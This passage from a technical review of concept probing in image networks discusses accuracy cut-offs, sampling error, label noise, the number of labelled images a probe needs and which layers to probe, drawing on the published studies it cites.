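The bound depends on how common the concept is. If 5 per cent of images contain it, there are only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether it is present, and a 10 per cent error rate can leave up to 0.47 bits. A probe that scores 90 per cent on these images is therefore not guaranteed to have picked up any information about the concept.

A low score does not prove that a concept is absent, because there is no matching bound in the other direction. For example, a concept might be present when exactly one of two activations is high, with all four combinations of high and low equally common. The two activations then carry one full bit of information about the concept, enough to determine it completely, but the best linear probe classifies only three of the four combinations correctly and scores 75 per cent. The choice of layer also matters.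 De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) note in *Concept Probing* that performance depends heavily on which internal values the probe receives.

### Sampling error

A probe's test score is only an estimate of its true accuracy. A score $s$ on $n$ test images has a standard error of about $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 90 per cent, this margin is 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 images and 5.9 with 100. At the lower end of the interval, the guaranteed information falls from 0.53 bits to 0.47 with 1,000 images and to 0.37 with 100.

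The binomial distribution gives the chance that a probe scores 90 per cent or more:

| True accuracy | Passes with 100 test images | Passes with 1,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 88% | 33% | 3% |
| 90% | 58% | 53% |
| 92% | 82% | 99% |

With 1,000 test images, the cut-off separates probes whose true accuracy is 88 per cent from those at 92 per cent quite well. With 100, a third of the probes at 88 per cent pass and nearly a fifth of those at 92 per cent fail. These figures are for a fixed probe. Retraining it on other images produces a slightly different probe, so a concept near the cut-off can pass in one run and fail in the next, however large the test set is.

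### Choosing the best of many

Suppose someone probes 20 layers for one concept and keeps the best score, and the true accuracy is 88 per cent at every layer. With 1,000 test images and independent scores, the chance that at least one layer passes the cut-off is $1 - 0.973^{20}$, or about 42 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a single layer. With 100 images, at least one layer is almost certain to pass, and the best of the 20 scores will average nearly 94 per cent. In practice the best score is usually inflated less than this, because probes tested on the same images tend to get the same ones wrong.

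The same thing happens when somebody tries many kinds of probe, or screens a long list of concepts and then reports the scores of those that pass. The remedy is to split the labelled images into three sets: one to train the probes, one to choose among them, and one to measure the chosen probe's accuracy once. Luck on the selection images doesn't raise a probe's score on the final set. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) say in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that researchers should similarly evaluate descriptions of single neurons on different data from those that produced the descriptions.

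Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) followed this practice in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, where they labelled neurons in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways. Their main method, concept induction, searches about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for a description that separates the images that activate a neuron strongly from those that barely activate it. Two other methods, one based on the language model GPT-4, also proposed labels. They then searched Google Images for each label and counted it as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the resulting images activated the neuron. They kept a fifth of the images back for a second check.

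The three methods together produced 55 confirmed neuron-label pairs. On held-out images, 53 of them reached the 80 per cent cut-off again, and scores well above the cut-off mostly stayed high. The other two pairs had only just passed the first time, at 80.7 and 82.3 per cent, and fell to 71 and 78 per cent. The second check used only about 40 images per label, so part of that drop may be noise.

### Rare concepts and combined detections

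Test sets for probes are usually balanced, but the images to which people later apply the probes usually are not. Suppose a probe detects a concept in 90 per cent of the images that show it (its sensitivity) and correctly outputs "absent" for 90 per cent of those that don't (its specificity). Among 3,000 images, of which 5 per cent show the concept:

- 150 images show it, and the probe detects 135 of them.
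- 2,850 images lack it, and the probe wrongly detects it in 285.

Only 135 of the 420 detections (32 per cent) are right. An "absent" result is right more than 99 per cent of the time, but only because the concept is rare. For nine out of ten detections to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.5 per cent.

A balanced accuracy of 90 per cent also does not show how the errors divide between missed concepts and false detections. A probe with 80 per cent sensitivity and 100 per cent specificity makes no false detections, but one with 100 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity has the same balanced accuracy, and only 21 per cent of its detections are correct if the concept appears in 5 per cent of images. Judging a probe for a rare concept therefore requires both rates and the concept's frequency.

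Errors also accumulate when an explanation combines several concepts. If three detectors are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, all three are right on $0.9^3 \approx 73$ per cent of images. For eleven detectors, the figure is 31 per cent. For all three to be right on 90 per cent of images, each would need to be right about 96.5 per cent of the time. If the errors are not independent, the figure for three 90 per cent detectors can range from 70 per cent, if no two err on the same image, to 90 per cent, if they always err together, for example on blurred photographs.

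The train experiments did better than this because their probes were well above the cut-off. On network B, the probes for long trains and freight trains were about 97 and 95 per cent accurate, and multiplying these gives about 92 per cent for both being right. Leite and colleagues report entirely correct justifications for a similar share of type B images, 94.2 per cent, although some of those justifications involve other concepts.

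A wrong fact does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. If a theory defines type A as "war train or empty train" and the probe correctly detects a war train, falsely detecting an empty train as well doesn't change the conclusion. The share of images on which a theory agrees with the network can therefore be higher than the share on which all its facts are true.

### Moving the cut-off

Raising the cut-off α removes unreliable facts, but it also removes concepts. In the results on trains, the probes for passenger trains on network B and mixed trains on network C each scored just under 95 per cent. A cut-off of 95 per cent would have dropped both, losing one of the two kinds of train that make up type B and one of the two that make up type C.

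Lowering α risks accepting uninformative probes. A cut-off of 85 per cent would accept the uninformative traffic-signal probe from the earlier example, which scored 87.5 per cent.

For photographs, the accuracy cut-off α determines how many concepts are kept. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) trained linear probes for 170 concepts on a late layer of ResNet-18, a small image network, and kept the 168 that scored at least 70 per cent on held-out images. A 90 per cent cut-off would have left fewer than 100, removing "sofa" (78 per cent), "paper" (82) and "bedroom" (86), among others.

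Abid and colleagues also show what happens when a needed concept is missing. Their method explains a misclassified image by using concept activation vectors to search for a small change in the activations that would correct the network's answer. They trained networks on data with a planted bias, such as dogs that appear only with beds, and then deleted the biased concept from the list. For dogs with beds, the method returned "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard", which still roughly indicate the bias. For dogs with snow, it returned "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". A reader might guess snow from "mountain", but the list also includes unrelated concepts such as "minibike". When a cut-off removes a concept, the explanation may list neighbouring concepts instead, with no sign that one is missing.

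No published study appears to measure how changing α affects explanations when the probes stay fixed. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) offers the nearest comparison, though it filters labels rather than probes. It measures how well human concept annotations alone predict bird species, using four different thresholds for discarding uncertain annotations. Stricter filtering made the remaining annotations more reliable but left less information to predict from. Accuracy peaked at 37.5 per cent, and more flexible classifiers barely improved on linear ones. The same trade-off between reliability and information probably applies to α, but these results do not show where to set it.

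### Cut-offs in other studies

Other researchers have chosen quite different cut-offs. Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, discarded probes with accuracy below 75 per cent. They probed ResNet-50 with photographs labelled for about 200 concepts, then trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict the network's answers from the remaining probes' outputs. On a task with four classes (flower, dog, car and person), a tree at most five questions deep agreed with the network on 91 per cent of images, although the probes on the layer it used averaged only 84 per cent accuracy.

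This weakens Fulde's doubt that less accurate probes on real photographs could yield useful theories, though four classes that are easy to tell apart are a mild test. The tree also learns from the probes' outputs, including their errors. One of its branches leads from "wheel" to "car". If the wheel probe responded to shiny paintwork instead of wheels, the tree might fit the network just as well.

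Abid and colleagues justify their 70 per cent cut-off by saying that it works well empirically, while Dalal and colleagues call their own 80 per cent cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". The Dalal cut-off applies to the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron, not to accuracy, so it ignores how the neuron responds to all other images. One neuron received the confirmed label "central reservation" because it was active on 95.5 per cent of images with that concept, but it was also active on 85 per cent of the others. On a balanced set, treating any activity as a detection would be right only 55 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, none of the 20 labels that concept induction confirmed would pass a 90 per cent accuracy cut-off, and the best, "open fireplace, coffee table", would reach 86 per cent.

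The comparison is a little unfair, since it uses one neuron and counts even the faintest activity, whereas a probe can combine many neurons and set its own threshold. Dalal and colleagues found that the central-reservation neuron responds to 20 per cent of the other images when only activity above 40 per cent of its maximum counts, and to 3 per cent when the threshold is raised to 60 per cent. A stricter threshold would also let through fewer images of central reservations.

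They also used the held-out images to test whether each neuron responds more strongly to images of its labelled concept than to other images. Of the 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed. The exception was "building", whose images activated the neuron 81 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for other images. That difference could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.10$).

Oikarinen and colleagues explain why one-sided scores fail by imagining a neuron that responds to pets. They show it six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it is active on the first three.

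- The share of dog pictures that activate it is 100 per cent, so a rule based on this share accepts "dog", which is too narrow.
- The share of active pictures that show an animal is also 100 per cent, so a rule based on that share accepts "animal", which is too broad.
- Dividing the number of pictures that are both active and show the concept by the number that are either gives 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 1 only for "pet".

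This last measure is called intersection over union. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of the correct labels or adding extra ones, which should lower the score on any sound measure. Only five passed, including intersection over union and correlation, and plain accuracy failed. For a concept in 5 per cent of images, deleting half the labels lowers a perfect detector's accuracy only from 100 to 97.5 per cent, but halves its intersection over union.

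Some studies use a cut-off to exclude concepts that respond to too many images. *MACE* (2020) describes a method that extracts concepts from image networks, and in one experiment it discards any concept relevant to more than half of the test images.

Network Dissection, a 2017 method by Bau and colleagues, compares the region where a channel is highly active with the region that people have marked as showing the concept. It measures their overlap as intersection over union on pixels. According to *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, the channel represents the concept if the overlap exceeds a threshold. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two regions of equal size can pass it while sharing less than 8 per cent of their area.

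The criticism is fair about the word "represents", but an overlap of 0.04 is well above chance. If each region covers 1 per cent of all pixels, random placement gives an overlap of about 0.005. Pixel agreement makes the same 0.04 match look much better, at 98 per cent, because both regions leave most of the picture unmarked.

| Source of the rule | What it measures | Cut-off | Information guaranteed on a balanced concept |
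|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | probe accuracy | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Chyung and colleagues | probe accuracy | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| Abid and colleagues | probe accuracy | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| Dalal and colleagues | share of concept images that activate a neuron | 80% | none |
| Network Dissection | overlap of regions | 0.04 | depends on the regions' sizes |

The last column gives the guarantee if the scores are true accuracies. A cut-off of 70 per cent then guarantees less than a quarter of the information that a cut-off of 90 per cent does.

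A cut-off can also rest on human judgement. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses a similarity score to label neurons in vision transformers, another family of image networks, and sets the threshold separately for each network. The threshold was about 0.17 for three networks, close to the 0.16 at which people in an earlier user study found labels interpretable. A fourth network, DINOv2, had higher scores overall and a threshold of about 0.21. With one fixed threshold, DINOv2 would have seemed to contain more concepts than the others. Comparing networks by how many concepts pass a fixed α can mislead in the same way.

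### Alternatives to a fixed cut-off

One alternative is to require that the lower end of a confidence interval exceeds α. For 95 per cent confidence that the true accuracy is above 90 per cent, a probe needs 916 correct answers out of 1,000, or 96 out of 100. This rule rejects many good probes when there are few test images. A probe with a true accuracy of 93 per cent passes about 96 per cent of the time with 1,000 images but only 16 per cent of the time with 100. The confidence level applies to one probe at a time, so anyone screening 20 concepts needs a stricter level for each, or a separate selection set.

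A cut-off can also require a margin over a baseline, the accuracy that the same kind of probe reaches without the trained network, because some concepts are easier to detect than others. In the experiments by Chyung and colleagues, the five most accurate probes all detected colours, which a classifier could probably read from the raw pixels. A score of 80 per cent against a baseline of 55 may therefore be better evidence that the network represents a concept than a score of 92 against a baseline of 90.

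Testing the probe and the baseline on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because the difference in accuracy comes only from images that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose that among 1,000 images, only the probe is right on 60 and only the baseline is right on 40. The probe leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{60 + 40 - 20^2/1000}\,/\,1000$, also about 2 points, so the lead is barely distinguishable from luck. Using a margin rule still requires choosing how large the lead must be, and choosing the right baseline is a separate problem.

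Both rules still end in a yes-or-no decision. Fulde discusses a suggestion by Ferreira and colleagues to drop that decision and learn probabilistic theories that weight each concept according to its probe's accuracy. This could be done with Bayes' rule, where a detection multiplies the odds that the concept is present by the probe's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. The factor is $0.9/0.1 = 9$ for a probe with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, and 4 for one with 80 per cent.

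For the rare concept above, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19, which is the same 32 per cent probability found by counting. A cut-off of 90 per cent can also discard useful evidence. If two probes at 80 per cent detect the same concept and err independently, together they multiply the odds by 16. The cut-off rejects both, although together they give stronger evidence than one probe at 90 per cent.

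Of these alternatives, weighting uses the measurements most fully, but it loses the short, readable formulas that made the theories of the trains attractive. It would also require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, from enough images to be reliable, and some account of which probes err together. Weighting would not have revealed that the probe for the top-left traffic signal was uninformative. That probe responds to every image with the signal on and to a quarter of those with it off, so each detection would multiply the odds by four, just as a detection from an informative probe with 80 per cent accuracy would.

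## How many labelled images a probe needs

Every concept needs its own labelled images, so the amount of labelling work depends on how many images a probe needs. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared probing a trained network with training a new one to recognise the concept from pixels. They reused the twelve concepts that probes had detected best in the train experiments, four for each network. For each concept, they trained probes and convolutional networks on increasingly large sets of images, up to about 1,000. They set aside a fifth of the images for validation and tested on 1,000 others.

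The validation images were also used to choose between two designs for the probe and among 22 for the convolutional network. All 22 were similar to the probed networks or simpler. The probes were usually more accurate than the convolutional networks, and the difference was largest when there were few images.

The comparison favours the probes in two ways. It used the twelve concepts that probes had already handled best, and it required choosing among 22 designs for the network trained from pixels, which is hard with little data. With 100 labelled images, only 20 are left for validation, and if a network is 70 per cent accurate, an estimate of its accuracy from 20 images has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. But anyone training a network from pixels with 100 labels would face the same difficulty.

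The reduction applies only to concept labels, not to the 25,000 labelled images used to train each probed network. Probes therefore reduce the total amount of labelling only for someone who already has such a network.

### Why learned features save labels

To recognise a freight wagon from pixels, a network must learn to find the wagons, tell circles from other shapes, and ignore the tilt, the missing pixels and the landscape behind the train. A network that recognises type B trains has already had to learn most of this. Its activations for trains with a freight wagon may lie far from those for trains without one, and the probe only has to find the direction that separates them.

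A simple model shows how the number of images needed depends on this separation. Suppose the average activation for images with the concept lies a distance $D$ from the average for images without it, and activations scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ independent directions. The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the two averages as its weights and puts the threshold halfway between them.

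With $n$ training images of each kind, each component of the estimated difference has an error variance of $2/n$, so the squared error over all directions adds up to about $2d/n$. The estimated direction is therefore slightly wrong, and the two groups lie closer together along it than they could. The accuracy on new images is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D/2}{\sqrt{1 + 2d/(nD^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With 100 directions, this gives:

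| Training images in total | Well separated ($D = 4$) | Poorly separated ($D = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 62% |
| 50 | 95% | 72% |
| 200 | 97% | 79% |
| 500 | 97% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 83% |
| no limit | 98% | 84% |

The separation $D$ determines both the probe's final accuracy and how many labelled images it needs to get close to that accuracy. A probe for a concept that the network encodes poorly should therefore need more images and still be less accurate in the end.

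### Six datasets and eight networks

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured this on real photographs as well as on trains. Their 2025 study covers eight probed networks:

| Dataset | Task of the probed network | Its accuracy | Concepts probed | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 84.2% | 11 colours, shapes and textures, such as "furry" | 100 |
| DeepFashion | 12 kinds of clothing | 59.6% | 11 clothing attributes, such as "hooded" | 200 |
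| Places365 | 365 kinds of scene | 54.7% | 10 kinds of object, such as "ship" | 1,000 |
| CUB | 200 bird species | 85.8% | 11 bird attributes, such as "yellow belly" | 100 |
| GTSRB | 43 German traffic signs | about 98% | 10 sign features, such as "triangular" | 200 |
| XTRAINS (three networks) | one train type each | about 99% | the 11 train concepts used before | 1,000 |

The largest network, a vision transformer for ImageNet, has 85.8 million weights, and the smallest train networks have 421,000. On each network the researchers trained five types of probe: two linear classifiers (logistic regression and ridge regression), a set of decision trees, a small neural network, and a mapping network that selects its own input units. They used a quarter of each training set for validation, so "200 training images" means 150 for fitting and 50 for validation. All training and test sets were balanced.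 The researchers repeated everything five times with different samples and averaged the results over several layers.

For relevant concepts, accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 training images. With 250 images, about 0.8 per cent of the number used to train the probed networks, the probes reached on average 97.3 per cent of their highest measured accuracy. Non-relevant concepts needed more images and ended at a much lower accuracy, as the simple model predicts for poorly separated groups. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' explanation is that a network is less likely to retain information it does not need.

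The evidence on non-relevant concepts comes from only two of the six datasets, the trains and the traffic signs. In the traffic-sign dataset, the non-relevant concept is the pole that holds the sign. For the other four datasets, the researchers treated every concept as relevant, based on an expert identification guide for the birds and their own judgement for the rest. They counted a frog, for instance, as relevant to recognising scenes.

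### A plateau below the cut-off

A probe's accuracy can level off as images are added and still be too low to pass a cut-off. A probe that stays at chance level, for example, is at its maximum from the start. With 250 images, a probe that follows the average pattern reaches 97.3 per cent of its best accuracy. If its best accuracy is 90 per cent, it reaches 87.6 per cent and fails a 90 per cent cut-off. To pass with 250 images, it needs a best accuracy of at least 92.5 per cent.

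How many images it takes to pass depends heavily on how far the final accuracy lies above the cut-off. In the simple model with 100 directions:

- A concept with a final accuracy of 97.7 per cent passes a 90 per cent cut-off with about 18 images.
- With a final accuracy of 91.1 per cent, it needs about 500.
- With a final accuracy of 89.4 per cent, it never passes.

With 200 labelled images, the last two would score about 88 and 86 per cent. The sampling error of a typical test set would make it hard to tell which one is worth labelling more images for.

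Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, propose fixing the loss that counts as success and measuring how many examples it takes to reach it, whereas the usual approach fixes the number of examples and measures the loss. They use an artificial task to show why a score at one sample size can mislead. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even.

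Suppose one representation contains only a noisy copy of the label, wrong 12 per cent of the time, and another contains the raw bits. The noisy copy gives 88 per cent accuracy immediately and never improves. The raw bits are useless at first, but with $d$ linearly independent examples, a method that solves linear equations can work out which bits determine the label and make no more mistakes. The noisy copy therefore looks better when there are few examples, although only the raw bits can pass a 90 per cent cut-off.

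The task is contrived, and an ordinary linear probe could not solve it from the raw bits. But Whitney and colleagues also found on real data that the ranking of representations can change with the number of examples. So a comparison of two layers or two networks using probes trained on 50 images may not hold at 500.

The averages in the 2025 study also don't show how much concepts differ. An average of 92 per cent could mean that every concept passes a 90 per cent cut-off, or that a third of them score 80. For the birds and for ImageNet, each concept had only 100 test images. A score of 85 per cent on these has a margin of error of 7 points, or about 3 after averaging five repetitions if the test samples are independent. This is precise enough for an average over eleven concepts, but not for deciding which of them pass. So 200 images is a reasonable starting point, but anyone applying a cut-off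 needs a separate curve of accuracy against number of labelled images for each concept.

### Working with fewer images

Many researchers have used far fewer than 200 images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced concept activation vectors, recommended 10 to 20 images per concept, according to *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025). The 2025 study compared 10, 20 and 50 images per concept and found no trend in the quality of its importance scores. It used 20 because a higher minimum excluded too many concepts. Of its concepts, 82 had at least 10 images, 63 had at least 20, and only 43 had at least 50.

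Clay, König and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Concept Mapping*, used as few as one example image to define a concept. They first trained a network, without human labels, to move an agent through a simulated maze, rewarding it for reaching situations it could not predict. They then took five images of a concept such as "level door" (a door that leads to the next level) and recorded which pairs among 256 units were active together. They used the ten most consistent pairs as the definition. A new image counted as showing the concept if enough of these pairs were active in it.

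With one example, this method detected level doors significantly better than chance, and more examples improved it. It did badly on keys and on doors that need a key, which the agent had not learned to use, and this fits the pattern for non-relevant concepts. A second network, trained to recognise these objects from millions of labelled pictures, detected them more accurately through its own output layer. The five-example method needed more than five labels, because Clay and colleagues used further examples to choose how many active pairs were enough. One setting worked for all their concepts, so the extra examples are needed only once.

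More recent work recommends larger sets. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same probe as the simple model above, with weights that point from the average of all images to the average of the concept images. Schmalwasser and colleagues varied the number of images on three networks trained on ImageNet and found that accuracy stayed high with more than 60 images. They recommend at least 60 examples per concept and an equal number of random images for contrast. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses 50 images with the concept and 50 without.

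In *FastCAV*, probe accuracy also varied widely between concepts. With 60 concept images and 60 random ones, accuracy on ResNet-50 averaged 89 per cent over concepts and layers, with a spread of 15 points. On chest X-rays, where the concepts came from radiologists' reports, the average was only 72 per cent. Advice based on everyday objects and textures may therefore not apply to specialised images.

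A probe can become accurate with fewer labelled images than its weights need to settle. In the simple model with $D = 4$, two probes trained on separate sets of 50 images are each about 95 per cent accurate, but their directions differ by about 48 degrees. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar result on ResNet-50 with support vector machines, which are also linear classifiers. They kept the concept images fixed and changed only the random ones. Accuracy averaged 87 per cent, but the cosine similarity between the directions averaged only 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. With their own faster method, the similarity was 0.82. Part of the difference comes from randomness in training support vector machines.

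Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of the direction falls roughly as $1/N$ under mild conditions, where $N$ is the number of random images, and confirm it on images, text and tables. Doubling $N$ therefore roughly halves the variance, and it takes little effort because random images need no labelling. Someone who only wants to know whether a concept is detectable can stop adding images when accuracy levels off, but using the direction itself, for instance to change the network's activations, requires more.

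### Larger networks and reused images

A larger network gives the probe more activations, so it has more weights to fit with the same number of labels. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues expected this to leave probe accuracy unchanged or lower it slightly. To test this, they made larger and smaller versions of the train and traffic-sign networks. For the trains, they kept the convolutional part and resized and retrained only the fully connected layers. For the signs, they resized and retrained the whole network. They kept only versions whose accuracy was within 1.5 per cent of the original network's, so that probe accuracy would not simply reflect how well each network had learned its task.

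Probe accuracy rose slightly with network size, by 1.8 per cent on average for the largest versions. Shrinking the networks had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 3.9 per cent for the trains. The researchers suggest that a small network has to compress its information, which makes each concept harder to read out. Mapping networks lost little accuracy, probably because they can select units from several layers.

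It makes sense that extra units do little harm if they are mostly redundant. If a network contained two copies of every unit, a linear probe could split each weight between the copies and classify every image as before. However, all the networks in this test were small. The original sign network has 2.3 million weights, and the train networks have about half a million. Probes on the ImageNet transformer were accurate enough to show that probing a large network is feasible, but not how accurate they would have been on a smaller or larger version of it.

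A second worry is that a network may respond differently to images it was trained on, so a probe that learns from these responses might fail on new images. If it doesn't, researchers can reuse the network's training images and need only add concept labels. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues varied the share of the probe's training images that came from the network's own training set, from none to all, and always tested the probe on images new to the network. Accuracy stayed almost flat, and the fitted line's slope of −0.0041 was not significantly different from zero.

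This is encouraging for people with little data, but the test was an easy one. It covered only the train and traffic-sign networks, which are 98 to 99 per cent accurate on new images and so presumably respond to new and old images in much the same way. The danger is greater for a network that has memorised its training set. The clothing network, which is 59.6 per cent accurate, would have been a harder test, but it was trained on all the available training data, so there were no unused images for comparison.

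### Wrong labels in the training set

To test the effect of labelling errors, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues inverted the labels of randomly chosen training images. With 20 per cent of labels wrong, the probes lost an average of 9.3 per cent of their accuracy, so a probe that would have scored 90 per cent would score about 82. With more than 30 per cent of labels wrong, accuracy fell much faster.

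The simple model explains why. If a random share $\rho$ of the labels is flipped, some images end up in the wrong group, and the difference between the group averages is multiplied by $1 - 2\rho$. The probe then does about as well as one trained on $(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many correctly labelled images. For 500 images, that is equivalent to 180 correctly labelled images when 20 per cent of labels are wrong, 80 at 30 per cent and 20 at 40 per cent. Real probes lost more at 20 per cent than the model predicts, probably because they partly fitted the wrong labels, which a probe with thousands of weights can easily do.

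Real labelling errors are rarely random. The researchers checked the labels of the 11 bird attributes in CUB against the photographs and found that 18.2 per cent were wrong. In 93.4 per cent of these errors, the image was labelled with an attribute that was not visible. About 500 images were labelled "white crown", for example, but the white crown was not visible in 259 of them. Probes that used the original labels were 13.1 per cent less accurate than probes that used the corrected ones.

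One-sided labelling errors lower a probe's accuracy in a way that more images cannot fix. If a third of the images labelled "present" lack the concept, the average of that group moves a third of the way towards the average of the other group. The threshold halfway between the two averages shifts in the same direction, so the probe reports the concept in more images that lack it. For well-separated groups ($D = 4$), this lowers the final accuracy from 97.7 to about 95 per cent, however many images are used.

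Labelling errors also affect some concepts far more than others. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that predict a list of concepts and then predict the class from these alone. Their concept predictors are whole networks, not probes, but the concepts are again bird attributes from CUB. Inverting 20 per cent of the labels lowered average concept accuracy from 96.5 to 91.6 per cent. Accuracy fell to 66.5 per cent for the most affected 23 per cent of concepts and stayed at 99.0 per cent for the rest.

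Park and colleagues selected the vulnerable concepts by their losses, so this group was bound to look worse than the rest, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. They suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous. For nearly all bird species, the concepts that mattered most for the classification were among the vulnerable ones. An average over concepts would hide this damage. Changing the training method can reduce it. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a loss function that still performed well when 10 to 40 per cent of labels were inverted.

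### Wrong labels in the test set

Errors in the test labels do not make a probe worse, but they lower its score. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong, independently of the probe's mistakes. The probe's answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

A perfect probe has $a = 1$ and scores only $1 - e$. With 18.2 per cent of labels wrong, that is 81.8 per cent, well below a 90 per cent cut-off. A probe with a true accuracy of 90 per cent scores 75.4. Solving for $a$ gives the true accuracy a probe needs in order to pass:

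| Wrong test labels | Score of a perfect probe | True accuracy needed to score 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 2% | 98% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 94.4% |
| 8% | 92% | 97.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 18.2% | 81.8% | impossible |

In the counts that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues published, label error rates for individual bird attributes range from 12.2 per cent for "hooked seabird bill" to 29.3 per cent for "striped head". On test sets that use the original labels, a perfect probe would score 87.8 per cent for "hooked seabird bill", 83.6 per cent for "yellow belly" and 70.7 per cent for "striped head". Even with perfect probes, all 11 attributes would fail the cut-off, and a reader would conclude that the network encodes none of them reliably.

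The ceiling could also explain the 13.1 per cent loss reported for probes that used the original labels. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues write that they both trained and tested those probes on them. If so, wrong test labels alone would reduce the measured accuracy of a probe with a true accuracy of 80 per cent to 69 per cent, a relative loss of about 14 per cent. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much worse the probes themselves became, or that one-sided errors in training do more damage than random ones.

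The formula assumes that a probe cannot predict which labels are wrong. When the errors are systematic, it often can, and a cut-off can then select for the wrong concept. The researchers marked an attribute as absent whenever it was not visible, even if the species is known to have it. If some of the original labels were based on the species instead, a probe on a network that recognises species could reproduce them, even for birds whose crown or belly is hidden. That probe could score above the formula's ceiling and pass the cut-off, while a probe that responds only to visible white crowns would fail.

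If the errors are random and their rate is known, the formula can be reversed to give the true accuracy, $a = (m - e)/(1 - 2e)$. With 18.2 per cent of labels wrong, a measured score of 78 per cent corresponds to a true accuracy of 94 per cent. The correction also multiplies sampling error by $1/(1-2e)$, or about 1.6 in this case, so a margin of 5 points becomes about 8.

Checking the test labels by hand is safer, and a few hundred images per concept is manageable. If only some labels can be checked, the test set should come first, because more training images can largely make up for random errors in the training labels, while errors in the test labels bias the measured accuracy however large the test set is.

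## Which layers and units to probe

A probe trained on plenty of correctly labelled images can still miss a 90 per cent accuracy cut-off because its input comes from the wrong part of the network. The chosen layer may come before the network has formed a representation of the concept, or after it has discarded that information. A failed probe therefore shows only that this kind of probe could not detect the concept in those activations.

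### Output classes become easier to read with depth

Alain and Bengio measured how much the layer matters in a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The network consists mainly of 16 residual blocks, each of which adds its own result to the input it received. They trained one probe per block to predict the class. These are some of the error rates on validation images:

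| Where the probe reads | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 87% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The probes' error fell at every block except the eighth. The network's final layer is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the activations just before it to be linearly separable by class. Training does not require this of earlier layers, and Alain and Bengio regard their gradual improvement as a by-product.

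Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into one number, so the probe had 256 inputs at block 1 and 2,048 at block 16. Extra inputs can make classes easier to separate, which makes the comparison between blocks slightly uneven. But the error also fell among blocks with the same number of inputs, from 77 per cent at block 8 to 51 per cent at block 13, so the extra inputs can't explain the whole trend.

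A probe's success can also depend on how a researcher condenses the layer. Pooling keeps the strength of a filter's response but discards its location, which would ruin a probe for "signal at the top left". *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports that in the language model Llama-3-8B, a probe for "ambition" on layer 0 reached 87 per cent when its input was the average over the whole text. Layer 0 represents each piece of text without its context, so a probe given only the last piece seemed bound to fail.

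### Concepts that peak earlier

Training does not directly push the last layers to represent a concept that is not an output class. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so later layers cannot recover information that an earlier one drops. A bird network might first detect yellow patches and outlines, then combine them into a yellow belly, and finally merge the belly with other features into species scores. A probe for yellow bellies would then do best on the middle layers. Consistent with this pattern, the probe for long wagons on train network B did comparatively badly on late activations.

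In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared two concepts in ResNet-18 networks that they had trained on a tenth of ImageNet. The first, "snakes", combines 17 of the network's output classes, and its probes were more accurate in deeper layers. The second, "high-low frequency", is a border between fine texture and a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. Its probes were most accurate in intermediate layers.

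The contrast is what one would expect, but the way Konz and colleagues defined the second concept may have made it easier to detect in the middle layers. They defined it by the images that most strongly activated certain neurons in a middle layer of another network. They also had only 20 validation images for it.

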